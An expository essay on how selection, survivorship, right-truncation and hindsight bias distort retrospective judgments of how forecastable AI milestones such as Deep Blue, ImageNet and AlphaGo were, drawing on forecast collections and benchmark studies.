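# Selection and hindsight bias in retrospective studies of AI milestone forecastability

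## What retrospective studies of AI milestones claim, and the three cases they lean on

A retrospective study of AI forecastability starts from something an AI system has already done, such as beating the world chess champion, and judges how accurately people could have predicted its date. Researchers and AI companies often make such judgments, sometimes with data and sometimes in passing, and they keep returning to the same three events. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, an image classifier passed a measured human error rate on the ImageNet test in 2015, and the Go program AlphaGo beat the best human players in 2016 and 2017. People's conclusions about these events affect what they expect of later ones. If a careful observer could have read the dates off a graph, later achievements might be predictable the same way. But a government or company that relies on expert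 forecasts may get very little warning if these events came a decade before experts expected them.

### How such a study works

A milestone here is a stated level of AI performance, and its crossing is the first time an AI system reaches that level. Forecastability is how accurately someone could have predicted the date of the crossing from what people knew beforehand.

In the fullest version of such a study, a researcher picks a milestone, collects the best scores of earlier systems with their dates, and plots them. She then hides every score after a chosen year, fits a line or curve to the rest, and extends it to the milestone to get a forecast date. This method is called trend extrapolation, and a forecast made today using only the data available at the earlier date is called a hindcast. The forecast error is the actual crossing date minus the forecast date, so it is positive when the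 crossing came later than forecast. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and his error was at least thirty years.

Much of the published work claims much less than this. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, tracks chess programs by Elo rating, the number that ranks players by their results. A beginner has about 800, and the best human rating on record is 2882. Programs stood at about 800 in 1957 and passed the top human rating in 2006, 49 years later. The starting point comes from an older graph whose sources AI Impacts could not find. For Go, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) gives more than thirty years. Its early figures are partly informed guesses, because Go programs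 seldom played in human tournaments and so had no ratings. These durations leave open whether anyone could have predicted them, so citing them as evidence of forecastability requires an inference that the studies don't make.

### Deep Blue, ImageNet and AlphaGo

Kasparov easily beat Deep Blue's predecessor, Deep Thought, in two fast games in 1989. In February 1996, in Philadelphia, he lost the opening game of a match against Deep Blue but won the match 4–2. It was the first time a reigning champion had lost a game to a computer under regular time controls. Deep Blue won the rematch, held in New York from 3 to 11 May 1997, by 3.5–2.5, according to *Deep Blue*, IBM's own history of the machine.

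Deep Blue's 1997 win over Kasparov was close. The match was tied after five games, and in the sixth Kasparov blundered in the opening and resigned after 19 moves. In *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, the computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat (1997) add that he had resigned the second game in a position he could have drawn. They thought he had played the better chess overall. If Kasparov had played one game better, the milestone might well have come later, and extrapolating from earlier chess ratings could not have settled whether he would.

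ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. In the yearly contest built on it, a program gets five guesses from a list of 1,000 categories for each picture, and it errs if none is right. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), the best entry in 2010 had an error rate of 28.2%, and AlexNet, a deep neural network, reduced this to 15.3% in 2012. The 2014 winner reached 6.66%. In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported 4.94%, just under the 5.1% that other researchers had recently measured for a trained human. The paper cautioned that this did not make machine vision better than human vision in general, since programs still failed on pictures that people find easy.

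AlphaGo, a Go program built by the AI company DeepMind, played its first professional opponent, the European champion Fan Hui, in private from 5 to 9 October 2015 and won 5–0. *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016) announced the result on 27 January 2016. The program then played Lee Sedol, whom many considered the strongest player of the previous decade, in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016. Lee won only the fourth of the five games, according to the game-by-game record in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016). In May 2017, AlphaGo won all three games against Ke Jie, then the world number one, in Wuzhen. *AlphaGo’s next move* (DeepMind, 2017) describes that event as the program's last match. Writers usually date the milestone to the Seoul match, though Grace prefers 2017.

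### Smooth, derivable, forecast

Someone who calls one of these crossings predictable may mean that the scores, plotted today, lie on a smooth curve; that a person at some earlier date could have derived the crossing date from what was then available; or that somebody published a forecast that came true. Writers switch between these claims without noticing, usually starting from the curve because they can see it, though a smooth curve guarantees neither of the other two.

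ImageNet error fell along a smooth curve, but an observer in 2011 could not have derived from it the date when machines would overtake humans. The winning error roughly halved every two years from 2010 to 2014, and the 2015 result lies close to the same path. By the end of 2011, however, only two contests had taken place, and AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* points out that every team in both had mislabelled at least a quarter of the pictures. The fastest progress an observer could have seen was therefore a fall from 28.2% to 25%, or 3.2 percentage points in a year. A straight line at that pace reaches the human error rate of 5.1% in 2017. A constant percentage decline, which is nearer to the shape of the later scores, reaches it in 2024. Machine error actually fell below 5.1% in early 2015. Both hindcasts also give the observer the human figure, which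 nobody published until 2014.

The verdict "smooth" can also rest on very little data. AI Impacts concluded that AlexNet was not a discontinuity of more than ten years, meaning that it did not deliver over ten years of progress at once, measured at the earlier pace. AI Impacts estimated that pace from two years of contest data. A system can jump several years ahead of such a trend and still fall below the ten-year threshold.

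*Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book about AI risk, raises a more general version of the problem. It accepts that steady trends often continue for another year or two, but argues that nobody knows which level of a trend corresponds to which ability. For example, one can extrapolate perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text, without knowing what level of perplexity brings competent chess. That seems right for perplexity, but the objection is weaker where the plotted score and the milestone share a scale, as with chess ratings.

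Chess is the better example of smooth progress that the relevant experts failed to turn into an accurate forecast. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that improvements in the areas it studied, which included chess and Go, tended to form "a relatively smooth curve on the scale of years". Yet before the 1997 rematch against Deep Blue, most experts expected Kasparov to score at least four points out of six, and Schaeffer and Plaat wrote afterwards that most of the computer chess community had not yet expected the machine to win. According to IEEE Spectrum, Murray Campbell of the Deep Blue team said they were confident the new machine was much better than the old one but did not expect it to win. Progress can be smooth on the scale of years without showing in which year a program will beat the world champion.

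### Opposite lessons from the same cases

DeepMind has presented AlphaGo's success as a surprise from the start. Silver and Hassabis wrote in January 2016 that experts had predicted it would take at least ten more years for a program to beat an elite professional. After the Seoul match, Hassabis said the win came a decade earlier than "many predicted", and he repeated the claim for the tenth anniversary in *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026). Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, the company's standing page on the program, replaces "many" with "experts" and describes them as a decade out. None of these accounts names any forecasters or gives their number, so a reader cannot tell whether the ten-year estimate was a consensus or a handful of remarks.

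Others did not find the same match surprising. The day after the announcement, Irpan (2016), who had spent two semesters on the search method then central to computer Go, called AlphaGo "very impressive, but not surprising", though he already knew the result when he wrote this. In an exchange about forecasting with fellow AI safety researchers Ajeya Cotra and Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano told Yudkowsky that he was overestimating the size of AlphaGo's jump. He asked Yudkowsky whether the arrival of neural networks would stand out on a graph of chess engine quality over time. He thought Go had progressed quickly because so few people had invested in it before.

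Christiano describes the shape of a curve and DeepMind describes what experts expected, and both could be right about the past. But their claims suggest different approaches to forecasting. People who focus on the curve will extrapolate it and assume that surprised experts hadn't looked at the graph, while those struck by the experts' surprise will distrust any predicted date, even one extrapolated from a graph. Three cases seem too few for either side to persuade the other, and the way those cases came to everyone's attention makes persuasion harder.

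### Samples, survivors and hindsight

To illustrate the statistical problem, suppose a woman wants to know whether new restaurants in her town are a safe investment. She talks to the owners along the main street and finds that nearly all of them make money. But she has spoken only to owners whose restaurants are still open, and missed those that went bankrupt. This is survivorship bias, the error that comes from seeing only the cases that lasted or succeeded. She needed a list of every restaurant that had opened in the town over, say, the past twenty years. Statisticians call this a sampling frame, the full list of cases from which a study draws its sample. Survivorship bias is one form of selection bias, which arises whenever the cases someone studies differ systematically from the cases the conclusion is about. Visiting only the streets near the station could also cause selection bias,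 because restaurants there may differ from those in the rest of the town.

She then asks a neighbour about a bistro that closed last spring, and he tells her that anyone could have seen it coming. He may have seen it coming himself, but people who know how something turned out tend to judge it more predictable than they would have beforehand. Psychologists have measured this tendency, called hindsight bias, in experiments. A complete list of restaurants would fix her sample, but it wouldn't correct any hindsight bias in the neighbour's account.

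Relying on chess, Go and ImageNet introduces survivorship bias, because in each case somebody set a milestone, a system reached it, and the event became famous. A proper sampling frame for AI milestones would also include those that no system has reached and those that people have forgotten.

### How few histories the lessons rest on

Collections of past forecasts have the same weakness as collections of past achievements. Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed the record for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, to test the common view that AI has a history of hype and that today's forecasts should therefore be trusted less. He studied human-level AI in general rather than single milestones, but the reasoning also involves finding a pattern in the past and applying it to the present.

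He read or skimmed several histories of the field and traced the well-known forecasts to their originals. The histories disagreed about basic things. One places a "dose of reality" in 1966–1973, while another calls the decade from 1975 the field's "boomtimes". Some of the famous quotations were also disputed or repeated without their context. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article has enough other errors (it calls Alan Turing "Ronald") to make his denial plausible. Simon's much-repeated line from 1960, that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, comes from a passage where he expects people to keep the advantage in jobs that need flexible handling of rough surroundings.

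The largest collection Muehlhauser used held 65 individual forecasts, about 70% of which came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists, and people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Contractors working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, had assembled the original collection. One of those futurists had co-founded the institute, which had also created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews. Muehlhauser thought the collection might be a "heavily biased sample", largely because the searchers had gathered the forecasts that were easy for them to find. He came across several others that they had missed. The collection had only three forecasts from 1971 to 1992, all extrapolations of computer power.

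Most early AI papers did not predict how fast the field would move, and Muehlhauser suspected that sceptics had less reason than optimists to write about it. A 1972 survey gives this some support. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 42% put human-level AI more than fifty years away. That is more cautious than popular accounts of the period suggest, though some of the early optimism had worn off by then. Muehlhauser knew of no other such survey between then and 2005.

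He also tried to work out what he would have believed at the time. He guessed that the optimists might have persuaded him if he had spent fewer than 15 hours reading in the 1950s or 60s, but that after more than 40 hours he would probably have sided with doubters such as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose 1965 critique of AI he found impressive. He admitted, though, that he could never know how Dreyfus reads to someone who hasn't seen the fifty years that followed.

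## What happens when only crossed thresholds are counted

When a collection of AI milestones includes only crossed thresholds, the forecasts it leaves out are mostly those that named too early a date, because such an error takes years to show up. Simon's 1957 forecast about chess is now a standard example of a late crossing, but a researcher who collected crossings in 1990 would have missed it because no computer had yet beaten the world champion.

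### Where the cut-off falls

Let F be the date forecast for a milestone, A the date when a system crosses it, and C the date of the study. The forecast error is e = A − F. If the researcher counts only crossings, a milestone enters the sample when A ≤ C, which is the same as e ≤ C − F. A study from 2015 can therefore include a milestone forecast for 2010 only if it was crossed at most five years late. If the crossing comes in 2020, the study omits the ten-year error and does not even record that the error exceeds five years.

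Now take all the milestones forecast for F, including those that no system has crossed. Write f(e) for the density of their errors, meaning how common an error of size e is, and G(x) for the share of them whose error is x or less (the cumulative distribution of errors). Within the sample, the density becomes

f(e) / G(C − F), for e ≤ C − F,

and zero for any larger error. G(C − F) is the share of milestones that made it into the sample, and dividing by it makes the visible shares add up to one. If only half of them made it, every visible error looks twice as common as it is. Milestones that no system ever crosses have no finite error, so they keep G below one however long the researcher waits.

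Statisticians call this right truncation, and much of their work on it concerns epidemics. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) describes a sample of people who had died with COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. Someone whose symptoms began on 20 March would be in the sample only if they died in under 16 days, and someone who fell ill on 31 March only if they died in under five. Recent patients therefore seem to die faster even if the disease has not changed. Milestone forecasts should show a similar pattern. In a 2015 study, a forecast for 1980 can be at most 35 years too early and a forecast for 2010 at most five, so forecasters would appear to have become less optimistic over time even if they had not.

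The sample also doesn't show how many cases are missing. Seaman and colleagues show that right-truncated data alone are not enough to determine what share of the population lies beyond the cut-off, so fifty crossings might come from a list of fifty milestones or of five thousand. Fitting a curve to the observed errors produces an estimate, but the estimate depends on the part of the curve where there are no data, and a good fit elsewhere does little to support it.

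A researcher who also lists the uncrossed milestones is much better off. Her data are right-censored, meaning she knows only that no system had crossed those milestones by the date of the study. She can still calculate the share of on-time crossings correctly, though she cannot yet say how late the others will be, and statisticians have estimators for such data.

The distortion can be large. *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* (Overton, Stage and colleagues, 2020) estimated the incubation period of COVID-19 from 65 people who had travelled from Wuhan, using data up to 20 January 2020. Correcting for truncation raised the mean from 3.49 days to 4.69 and moved the day by which 99% of patients would have symptoms from the tenth to the fourteenth. The correction required an estimate of how fast infections were growing and an assumption about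 the shape of the distribution, which earlier work on incubation periods could support. AI milestones have no comparable body of complete cases to suggest a shape, and systems may never cross some of them.

### A hundred milestones forecast for 2010

Suppose people have forecast 100 milestones for 2010. AI systems cross 25 of them in 2000, 25 in 2010 and 25 in 2020, and never cross the remaining 25. A researcher who collects crossings in 2015 finds 50, of which half came on time, half came ten years early and none came late. In the full set, 25% came on time, 25% came early, and 50% came late or not at all. Here C − F is 5 and G(5) is 0.5, so the formula doubles the on-time and early shares from 25% to 50%.

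She would wrongly conclude from her 50 cases that forecasters get the date right twice as often as they do. She would also wrongly conclude that they are too cautious, because the milestones in her sample arrived an average of five years earlier than forecast. In fact, twice as many milestones ran late as came early.

If she repeats the study in 2025, she finds 75 crossings, split equally between early, on time and late, with an average error of zero. Her count still omits the 25 thresholds that no system will ever cross. In 2005 she would have found only 25 crossings, all of them ten years early, and might have concluded that nobody can date AI milestones. Counting only crossings can therefore make AI look less forecastable than it is if the study comes before the forecast date, or more forecastable if it comes after.

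But few people who write about AI's past collect every crossing. Someone interested in surprises might pick the 25 early crossings in 2015 and find that 0% came on time, while someone interested in smooth successes might pick the 25 crossings from 2010 and report that 100% did.

| Milestones counted | Number | Early | On time | Late or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 100 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
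| Crossings up to 2005 | 25 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Crossings up to 2015 | 50 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Crossings up to 2025 | 75 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Only surprises, in 2015 | 25 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Only smooth successes, in 2015 | 25 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The sign of the bias depends on the selection rule, and it is unclear which rule produced the famous cases. People usually cite AlphaGo as a surprise, and often cite chess for its long, regular curve. We can't tell from their fame alone whether the two cases together make milestones look more or less forecastable than they are.

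### Events that arrive before their deadline

The situation in the 2005 study can arise in practice, because people often review a forecast as soon as the event happens, which can be long before the deadline. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, studied how this affects a forecaster's record, and he counts technological milestones among the affected events. He simulated 100,000 events that could each happen at any time, gave each a random deadline, and included a perfect forecaster who knew the exact probability that each event would happen by its deadline. He then checked the forecaster's record at ten successive dates. At the first nine, events had happened more often than the forecasts implied, so the perfect forecaster looked too cautious. This happened because a question whose deadline was still ahead could enter the record only if the event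 had already happened. By the last date all the deadlines had passed, and the forecasts matched the outcomes.

Lehmann found the same effect in data from Metaculus, a forecasting website. By August 2024 the site had 2,018 resolved yes-or-no questions, 35 of which had deadlines still to come. One was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. It was in the data because they had already done so; otherwise the question would still have been open. Including the 35 questions raised the frequency of events for a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points. Lehmann notes that the shift could only have been upwards, but its size is notable because these questions made up just 1.7% of the total. The distortion is probably much larger in a collection of crossed AI thresholds, which has no equivalent of the Metaculus questions that resolved "no".

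DeepMind's claim that AlphaGo came a decade early is subject to selection bias. The claim dates from January 2016, so the experts must have forecast the milestone for 2026 or later. Of all the milestones that experts then placed that far off, only those that came at least ten years early could have made news in 2016. The Go forecasts may well have been poor, but to conclude that experts are generally too cautious about AI, one would need to know how many other milestones they had placed a decade away and how many of those took at least that long.

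In *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, a project of the research group Rethink Priorities, Charles Dillon looked at 41 questions that asked when some AI development would happen. Seven had resolved, six of them early. Five of those six events happened before the date by which forecasters had given them only a 25% chance of happening. Judged on those seven questions alone, forecasters had badly underestimated the pace of AI progress.

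Dillon then checked how many of all 41 questions forecasters had expected to resolve by the time of his study. They had given eleven of them at least a 25% chance. Even the lowest probabilities in the bands he reports imply that nearly six of the eleven should have resolved, but only four had. This is weak evidence, as Dillon says, that forecasters expected events too soon, the opposite of what the seven resolved questions suggest. Three of the other thirty questions had also resolved, and his data were too coarse to show whether that was more than forecasters expected. The person who wrote many of the open questions also told him that up to 40 were overdue for resolution, but then never resolved them, so a few of the apparently uncrossed thresholds may have been crossed without anyone recording it.

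### Choosing cases by their outcome

Political scientists call this mistake selection on the dependent variable, or choosing cases by the outcome one wants to explain. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, showed how much it can matter. Scholars trying to explain fast growth in developing countries had mostly studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments tightly controlled workers, and many of the scholars concluded that repressing labour promotes growth. Geddes scored a much wider set of developing countries for labour repression, from 1 to 4, and compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982. Repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth in a sample of East Asian countries, but only 7% in the wide sample, where the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly.

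A specialist on East Asia could get the 56% without choosing any country for its growth rate. But East Asian countries grew by an average of 5.2% a year over the period, against 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa, so choosing the region also selected for fast growth. If AI problems with long, clean records also tend to progress smoothly, picking problems for their records may introduce a similar bias.

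Geddes's second example concerns causes. The sociologist Theda Skocpol studied the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions and argued that foreign threats contributed to virtually all revolutionary crises. Geddes looked at Latin American countries that had the kind of peasant villages and landowning class that Skocpol's theory also requires. She found seven cases in which a country lost a war, and either lost territory or was invaded, but had no revolution within twenty years. In one case, Bolivia, a revolution followed a defeat, and two other revolutions occurred without one. The countries were not a random sample, and Geddes did not claim to have refuted Skocpol. Explanations of why AI crossed a threshold need the same kind of test. Christiano's suggestion that Go progressed quickly because few people had invested in it before may be right, but checking it would require finding other neglected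 problems that suddenly attracted money, including any that progressed little afterward.

The choice of when to end a history can also select on the outcome. Albert Hirschman's study of inflation in Chile ended in 1961, after two years of unusually low inflation, and he argued that rival groups would in time see that pushing prices up was futile. Geddes extended the series to 1972 and found no sign that they had. Histories of AI milestones often end when the threshold is crossed, and the score at that point is by definition a record.

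Still, Geddes thought such studies useful for working out how something came about and for suggesting causes that researchers can then test on other cases. The histories of Deep Blue and AlphaGo are useful in this way because they show how teams built programs that beat human champions, but they cannot show how often people who set such a target reach it by the date they name.

Denrell (2003) argued in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* that risky practices look better among surviving firms than they are, because firms that adopt them are more likely to fail and drop out of the sample. Suppose cautious firms all earn 5%, while half of the risky ones earn 15% and the other half lose 5% and close. Both groups earn 5% on average, but among the firms still in business, the risky ones earn three times as much.

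The same illusion could make erratic fields of AI research look faster than they are. Suppose milestones in one field always arrive on the forecast date, while those in another are equally likely to arrive ten years early or ten years late. The forecasts are right on average in both fields. But if someone checks in 2015 on milestones forecast for 2010, the only ones reached in the erratic field will be those that arrived early, so the field may seem to beat expectations regularly.

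### A collection chosen for its jumps

AI Impacts has assembled a large collection of cases that leans towards surprises. Its researchers wanted to know how often technologies leap ahead of their past trend. They measured each leap as they did for AlexNet. Suppose a metric stood at 600 units five years ago, had been gaining two units a year, and now stands at 800. It has made 100 years of progress in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Grace (2020) reported on 37 trends in *Discontinuous progress in history*, from the size of ships to the temperature at which materials superconduct. She judged that ten events had clearly put some trend more than a century ahead, among them the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph cable.

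Most of the candidates came from people who already suspected a jump. The researchers asked for examples on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty and searched Google Images for abrupt graphs. They gathered about ninety suggestions, and around fifty possible trends were still unexamined or unfinished at the end of 2019. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* reports that the researchers followed no formal procedure for selecting cases and that the set is probably "heavily skewed in favor of having more large discontinuities". AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the project's results page, reports at least one large and clear jump in 32% of the 38 trends it counts, and treats this figure as an upper bound at best on the rate for technology in general. The true rate for the trends studied could be higher, though, because the researchers examined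 some of them for only part of their history.

Only two of the trends concern AI, the error rate on ImageNet and the rating of the best chess program on a Swedish list, and neither contained a jump of ten years or more. The chess rating rose so regularly from 1984 to 2018 that a four-year jump in 2008 stood out, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*. That jump came partly from the testers' switch to faster computers. Because the collection favours jumps, smooth results in it are slightly more informative, though Grace cautions that two trends "isn't very many". The Swedish list also tests programs on standard hardware, so it omits Deep Blue, the machine that made chess famous as an AI milestone.

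The method records only progress that runs ahead of trend. If a metric stands still for a century and then makes up the century's progress at once, AI Impacts counts no discontinuity. The collection therefore doesn't show how often the expected progress failed to arrive by the extrapolated date. Judging forecastability requires those cases as much as the jumps.

Grace's closing list of open questions included what a more random sample of trends would look like. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to find out in *A prior for technological discontinuities*, using fifty technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors presumably hadn't chosen entries with discontinuities in mind. He read up on each and judged that twelve (24%) had seen a big discontinuity. He guessed that about a third of the twelve would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would leave 8%, a quarter of AI Impacts' figure.

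Sempere made his judgments quickly and said he may have seen jumps too readily. AI Impacts had already investigated eight of his fifty technologies. He rated seven of the eight as plausible big discontinuities, and AI Impacts had confirmed three. The low figure depends on his guess about the stricter test, and it is a rate per technology, whereas AI Impacts counted trends. Even so, a drop from 32% to about 8% is roughly what one would expect when moving from cases suggested as jumps to a list compiled for another purpose.

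### Chess as a chosen domain

Examples of smooth progress can also be suspected of selection bias. In July 2021, in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano offered prizes of up to $10,000 for an experiment running old and new chess programs on old and new amounts of computing power. He hoped to separate gains due to better software from those due to bigger computers, and so to learn how fast AI might improve once much more effort goes into it. He granted that chess was not the most relevant domain for future AI, but chose it because it had "an unusually long history" and unusually clear and consistent measures of performance.

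A commenter answered that these were reasons for distrust. The commenter argued that a problem with an unusually long history is one on which progress has been unusually slow, and that the consistency of the chess record looked like "more selection bias", since Christiano had picked a domain without one huge breakthrough. The commenter claimed that in another domain a single paper had cut the computing needed for a problem by twenty orders of magnitude. The objection has some merit, because a problem that one new method solves within a year or two will never have a forty-year curve to study.

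Christiano agreed that board games are a selected group, because they gave researchers something obvious and simple to try, so progress began early. But he attributed the clean record mainly to measurement. Chess players have kept the same game and the same measure of performance, while image recognition researchers moved on to harder tasks. He also knew of very few sudden breakthroughs of the size the commenter described in problems that people already cared about. Their disagreement depends on why chess has such a long record. If the record is long because people find chess interesting and kept working on it, choosing chess for its data need not favour smooth progress. If it is long because no breakthrough ended it, chess was selected on its outcome, like Geddes's East Asian countries.

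Christiano's more general reply was that domains differ, and that one should learn about many of them before reasoning about a new one. He imagined Alice, who raises the commenter's objection every time and so never learns about anything, and Bob, who collects facts about many domains. He would bet on Bob to be more accurate about most topics, and he offered to pay for similar studies of other problems, such as factoring large numbers.

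That seems right, since Alice has nothing to base a forecast on, but Bob's advantage over her is smaller if he picks all his domains for their clean records. If clean records tend to go with smooth progress, ten such domains will be biased in the same direction as chess, and an eleventh will only make him more confident. He could partly correct for this by including problems for which people had set a target and a date, whether or not anyone later kept good data.

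## The trends that stalled, were abandoned or were hardly measured

AI researchers mostly track progress with benchmarks, which are fixed tests that give every system a score. They have published thousands, few as well known as ImageNet. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) studied what happened to the rest. They took 3,765 benchmarks for 947 tasks in computer vision and language processing from Papers With Code, the largest central collection of benchmark results. A benchmark needed only one reported result to be included, so the dataset comes fairly close to a sampling frame for the two fields.

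Only 1,935 of the benchmarks (51%) had results from three or more dates. A retrospective study needs at least about three, because a straight line fits any two points and a third is needed to test it. For the other 49%, the scores can't show whether progress was predictable. Researchers also concentrated on a minority of datasets. Among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as the other 78% combined.

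### The shapes of 1,079 curves

Ott and colleagues then drew a record line for each benchmark, showing the best score so far at each date. They kept lines with at least five entries spread over at least a year. That left 1,079 lines from 654 benchmarks, since some benchmarks report several measures. They rescaled every line to run from 0 to 1 and brought them all to a common length, so that only a line's shape affected how it was sorted. They sorted the lines with a self-organising map, a kind of neural network that places similar items near each other.

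The trends fell into three groups. The last column of the table gives the expected error of a straight-line forecast made before the curve bent.

| Shape | Curves | Share | Example in the paper | Expected forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous growth | 460 | 43% | ImageNet | No particular direction |
| Early growth, then flat | 378 | 35% | UCF101, recognising actions in video | Positive (forecast too early) |
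| Flat, then a burst | 241 | 22% | PROTEINS, classifying proteins | Negative (forecast too late) |

The paper uses ImageNet to illustrate continuous growth. Continuous growth is the largest group, but it contains fewer than half of the curves, so treating ImageNet as typical would misdescribe most of them.

The true share of stalls could be higher than the table shows. A benchmark whose first score was never beaten has only one entry in its record line, so it could not qualify. All 378 curves in the flat group therefore rose at some point. The most complete stalls are among the 3,111 benchmarks that the sorting left out, which also include many that researchers ignored.

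Gaps in the data could have the opposite effect. To estimate how much Papers With Code had missed, Ott and colleagues read 365 papers that cited twenty randomly chosen datasets. Fourteen reported a record score, and from these they estimated that the website held about a third of all records. Fourteen papers is a small sample, but if the estimate is roughly right, some steady climbs may look like a stall and a burst because the scores in between are missing. The method also put every curve into one of three groups, even when it fit none of them well.

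Ott and colleagues concluded that progress on benchmarks "remains rather unpredictable", but they didn't test any forecasts. Although we can see where a curve bends once we have all of it, we can't tell from its shape alone whether someone halfway along had other reasons to expect the bend.

### Tests that lasted long enough to study

Researchers who want good data naturally prefer benchmarks that people still use. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines why tests of language models stop being informative. The researchers found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released between January 2022 and November 2025. To stay in the study, a benchmark from these reports had to appear in at least five of them and have public documentation, clear scoring, text-only questions, and an up-to-date leaderboard (a public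 ranking of models) listing several models. The researchers added others from highly cited papers and from searches for underrepresented types, and ended with 60.

These rules suit their question, which required current scores to compare, but in a study of forecastability the five-report rule and the leaderboard rule act as survivorship filters. A test that developers adopted in 2022 and dropped after two reports because they made no headway would be left out of the sample. A test that every model masters within months may be left out too. The leaderboard rule excluded BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and it probably favours popular tests. Ott and colleagues found dedicated leaderboards for seven of twenty widely used datasets and for none of twenty little-used ones. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that their selection may overrepresent widely adopted benchmarks.

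Even among these survivors, they classed 29 of the 60 as highly saturated. They define a benchmark as stagnant when its top scores stop separating, and as saturated when those scores are also near its ceiling. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the gap's standard error, a measure of how much the gap could vary by chance. The index equals 1 when the two scores tie and approaches 0 as they spread out. A benchmark counts as highly saturated at 0.7 or above.

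The count of 29 depends heavily on how one calculates the standard error. Akhtar and colleagues treat each test as if it had only the square root of its real number of questions, so that a few enormous tests don't dominate the results. If the best model scores 90% on a 10,000-question test and the fifth scores 88%, the test is treated as having 100 questions. The standard error is then 4.4 percentage points, R is 0.45 and the index is 0.82, so the test is highly saturated. With all 10,000 questions, the standard error is 0.44 points, R is 4.5 and the index is practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues recalculated the index with full test sizes, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five, though the ranking from least to most saturated hardly changed.

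The index also doesn't distinguish stagnation from saturation, because it uses the best score so far as the ceiling. A test on which five models were stuck at 40% would count as saturated too. The 29 tests are best described as having at least stagnated by this measure, and some may have had plenty of room left for improvement.

Grace's 2013 survey includes an example of how choosing cases afterwards can affect how fast a field appears to improve. She examined programs for Boolean satisfiability, the problem of whether some combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. On 189 practical and handcrafted problems used in two consecutive competitions, the best programs took 35% less time on average after two years. The reductions ranged from almost zero to almost 100%, and a few problems took two to ten times longer. The researcher João Marques-Silva had separately selected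 problems to illustrate how fast the programs had improved. One of his took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996. The comparison is loose because the two collections cover different years and nobody knows what hardware he used. Grace nonetheless recommends relying on competitions, where people pick the problems before they know the results.

### Stalls inside computer Go

Long stalls can also go unnoticed when a field eventually succeeds. Grace estimated that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. In handicap games, the weaker player starts with extra stones on the board, so a program that needs fewer stones against the same opponent has become stronger. Progress looks less regular in the results of the Ing Cup, a contest that ran until 2000 and offered prizes to programs that could beat strong teenage players with fewer and fewer stones. In one year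 the record went from seventeen stones to thirteen. At another point it didn't change for three years, though the contest only recorded progress in two-stone steps.

From about 2000 to 2006, faster processors did little to improve Go programs, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. Chess programs could use extra speed to look further ahead, but Go programs had no good way to use it until 2006, when programmers introduced UCT, a search method that evaluates moves by playing out many quick games and can play more of them with more processors. Better programming may still have brought some progress before then. But someone who expected Go to follow chess because computers kept getting faster would have relied on a link between speed and strength that no longer held, and could not have known when it would return. There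 is also little data on these years, because the Ing Cup had ended and the tournament ratings that Grace collected from KGS, an online Go server, start in 2005.

After UCT, Go programs improved fast enough that people forgot the stall. Zen, one of the strongest, first held a steady rank of 3 dan on KGS in August 2010 and was at 5 dan by June 2011, according to *Computers reach 5d on KGS* (2011), a discussion on a Go forum. It reached 6 dan in March 2012. In the follow-up discussion, *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012), one player recalled that many had expected programs to enter the dan ranks and then stall, "but it just hasn't happened". Progress did stall soon afterwards. In January 2016, nearly four years after Zen reached 6 dan, an experimental version was in the 7-dan range only briefly.

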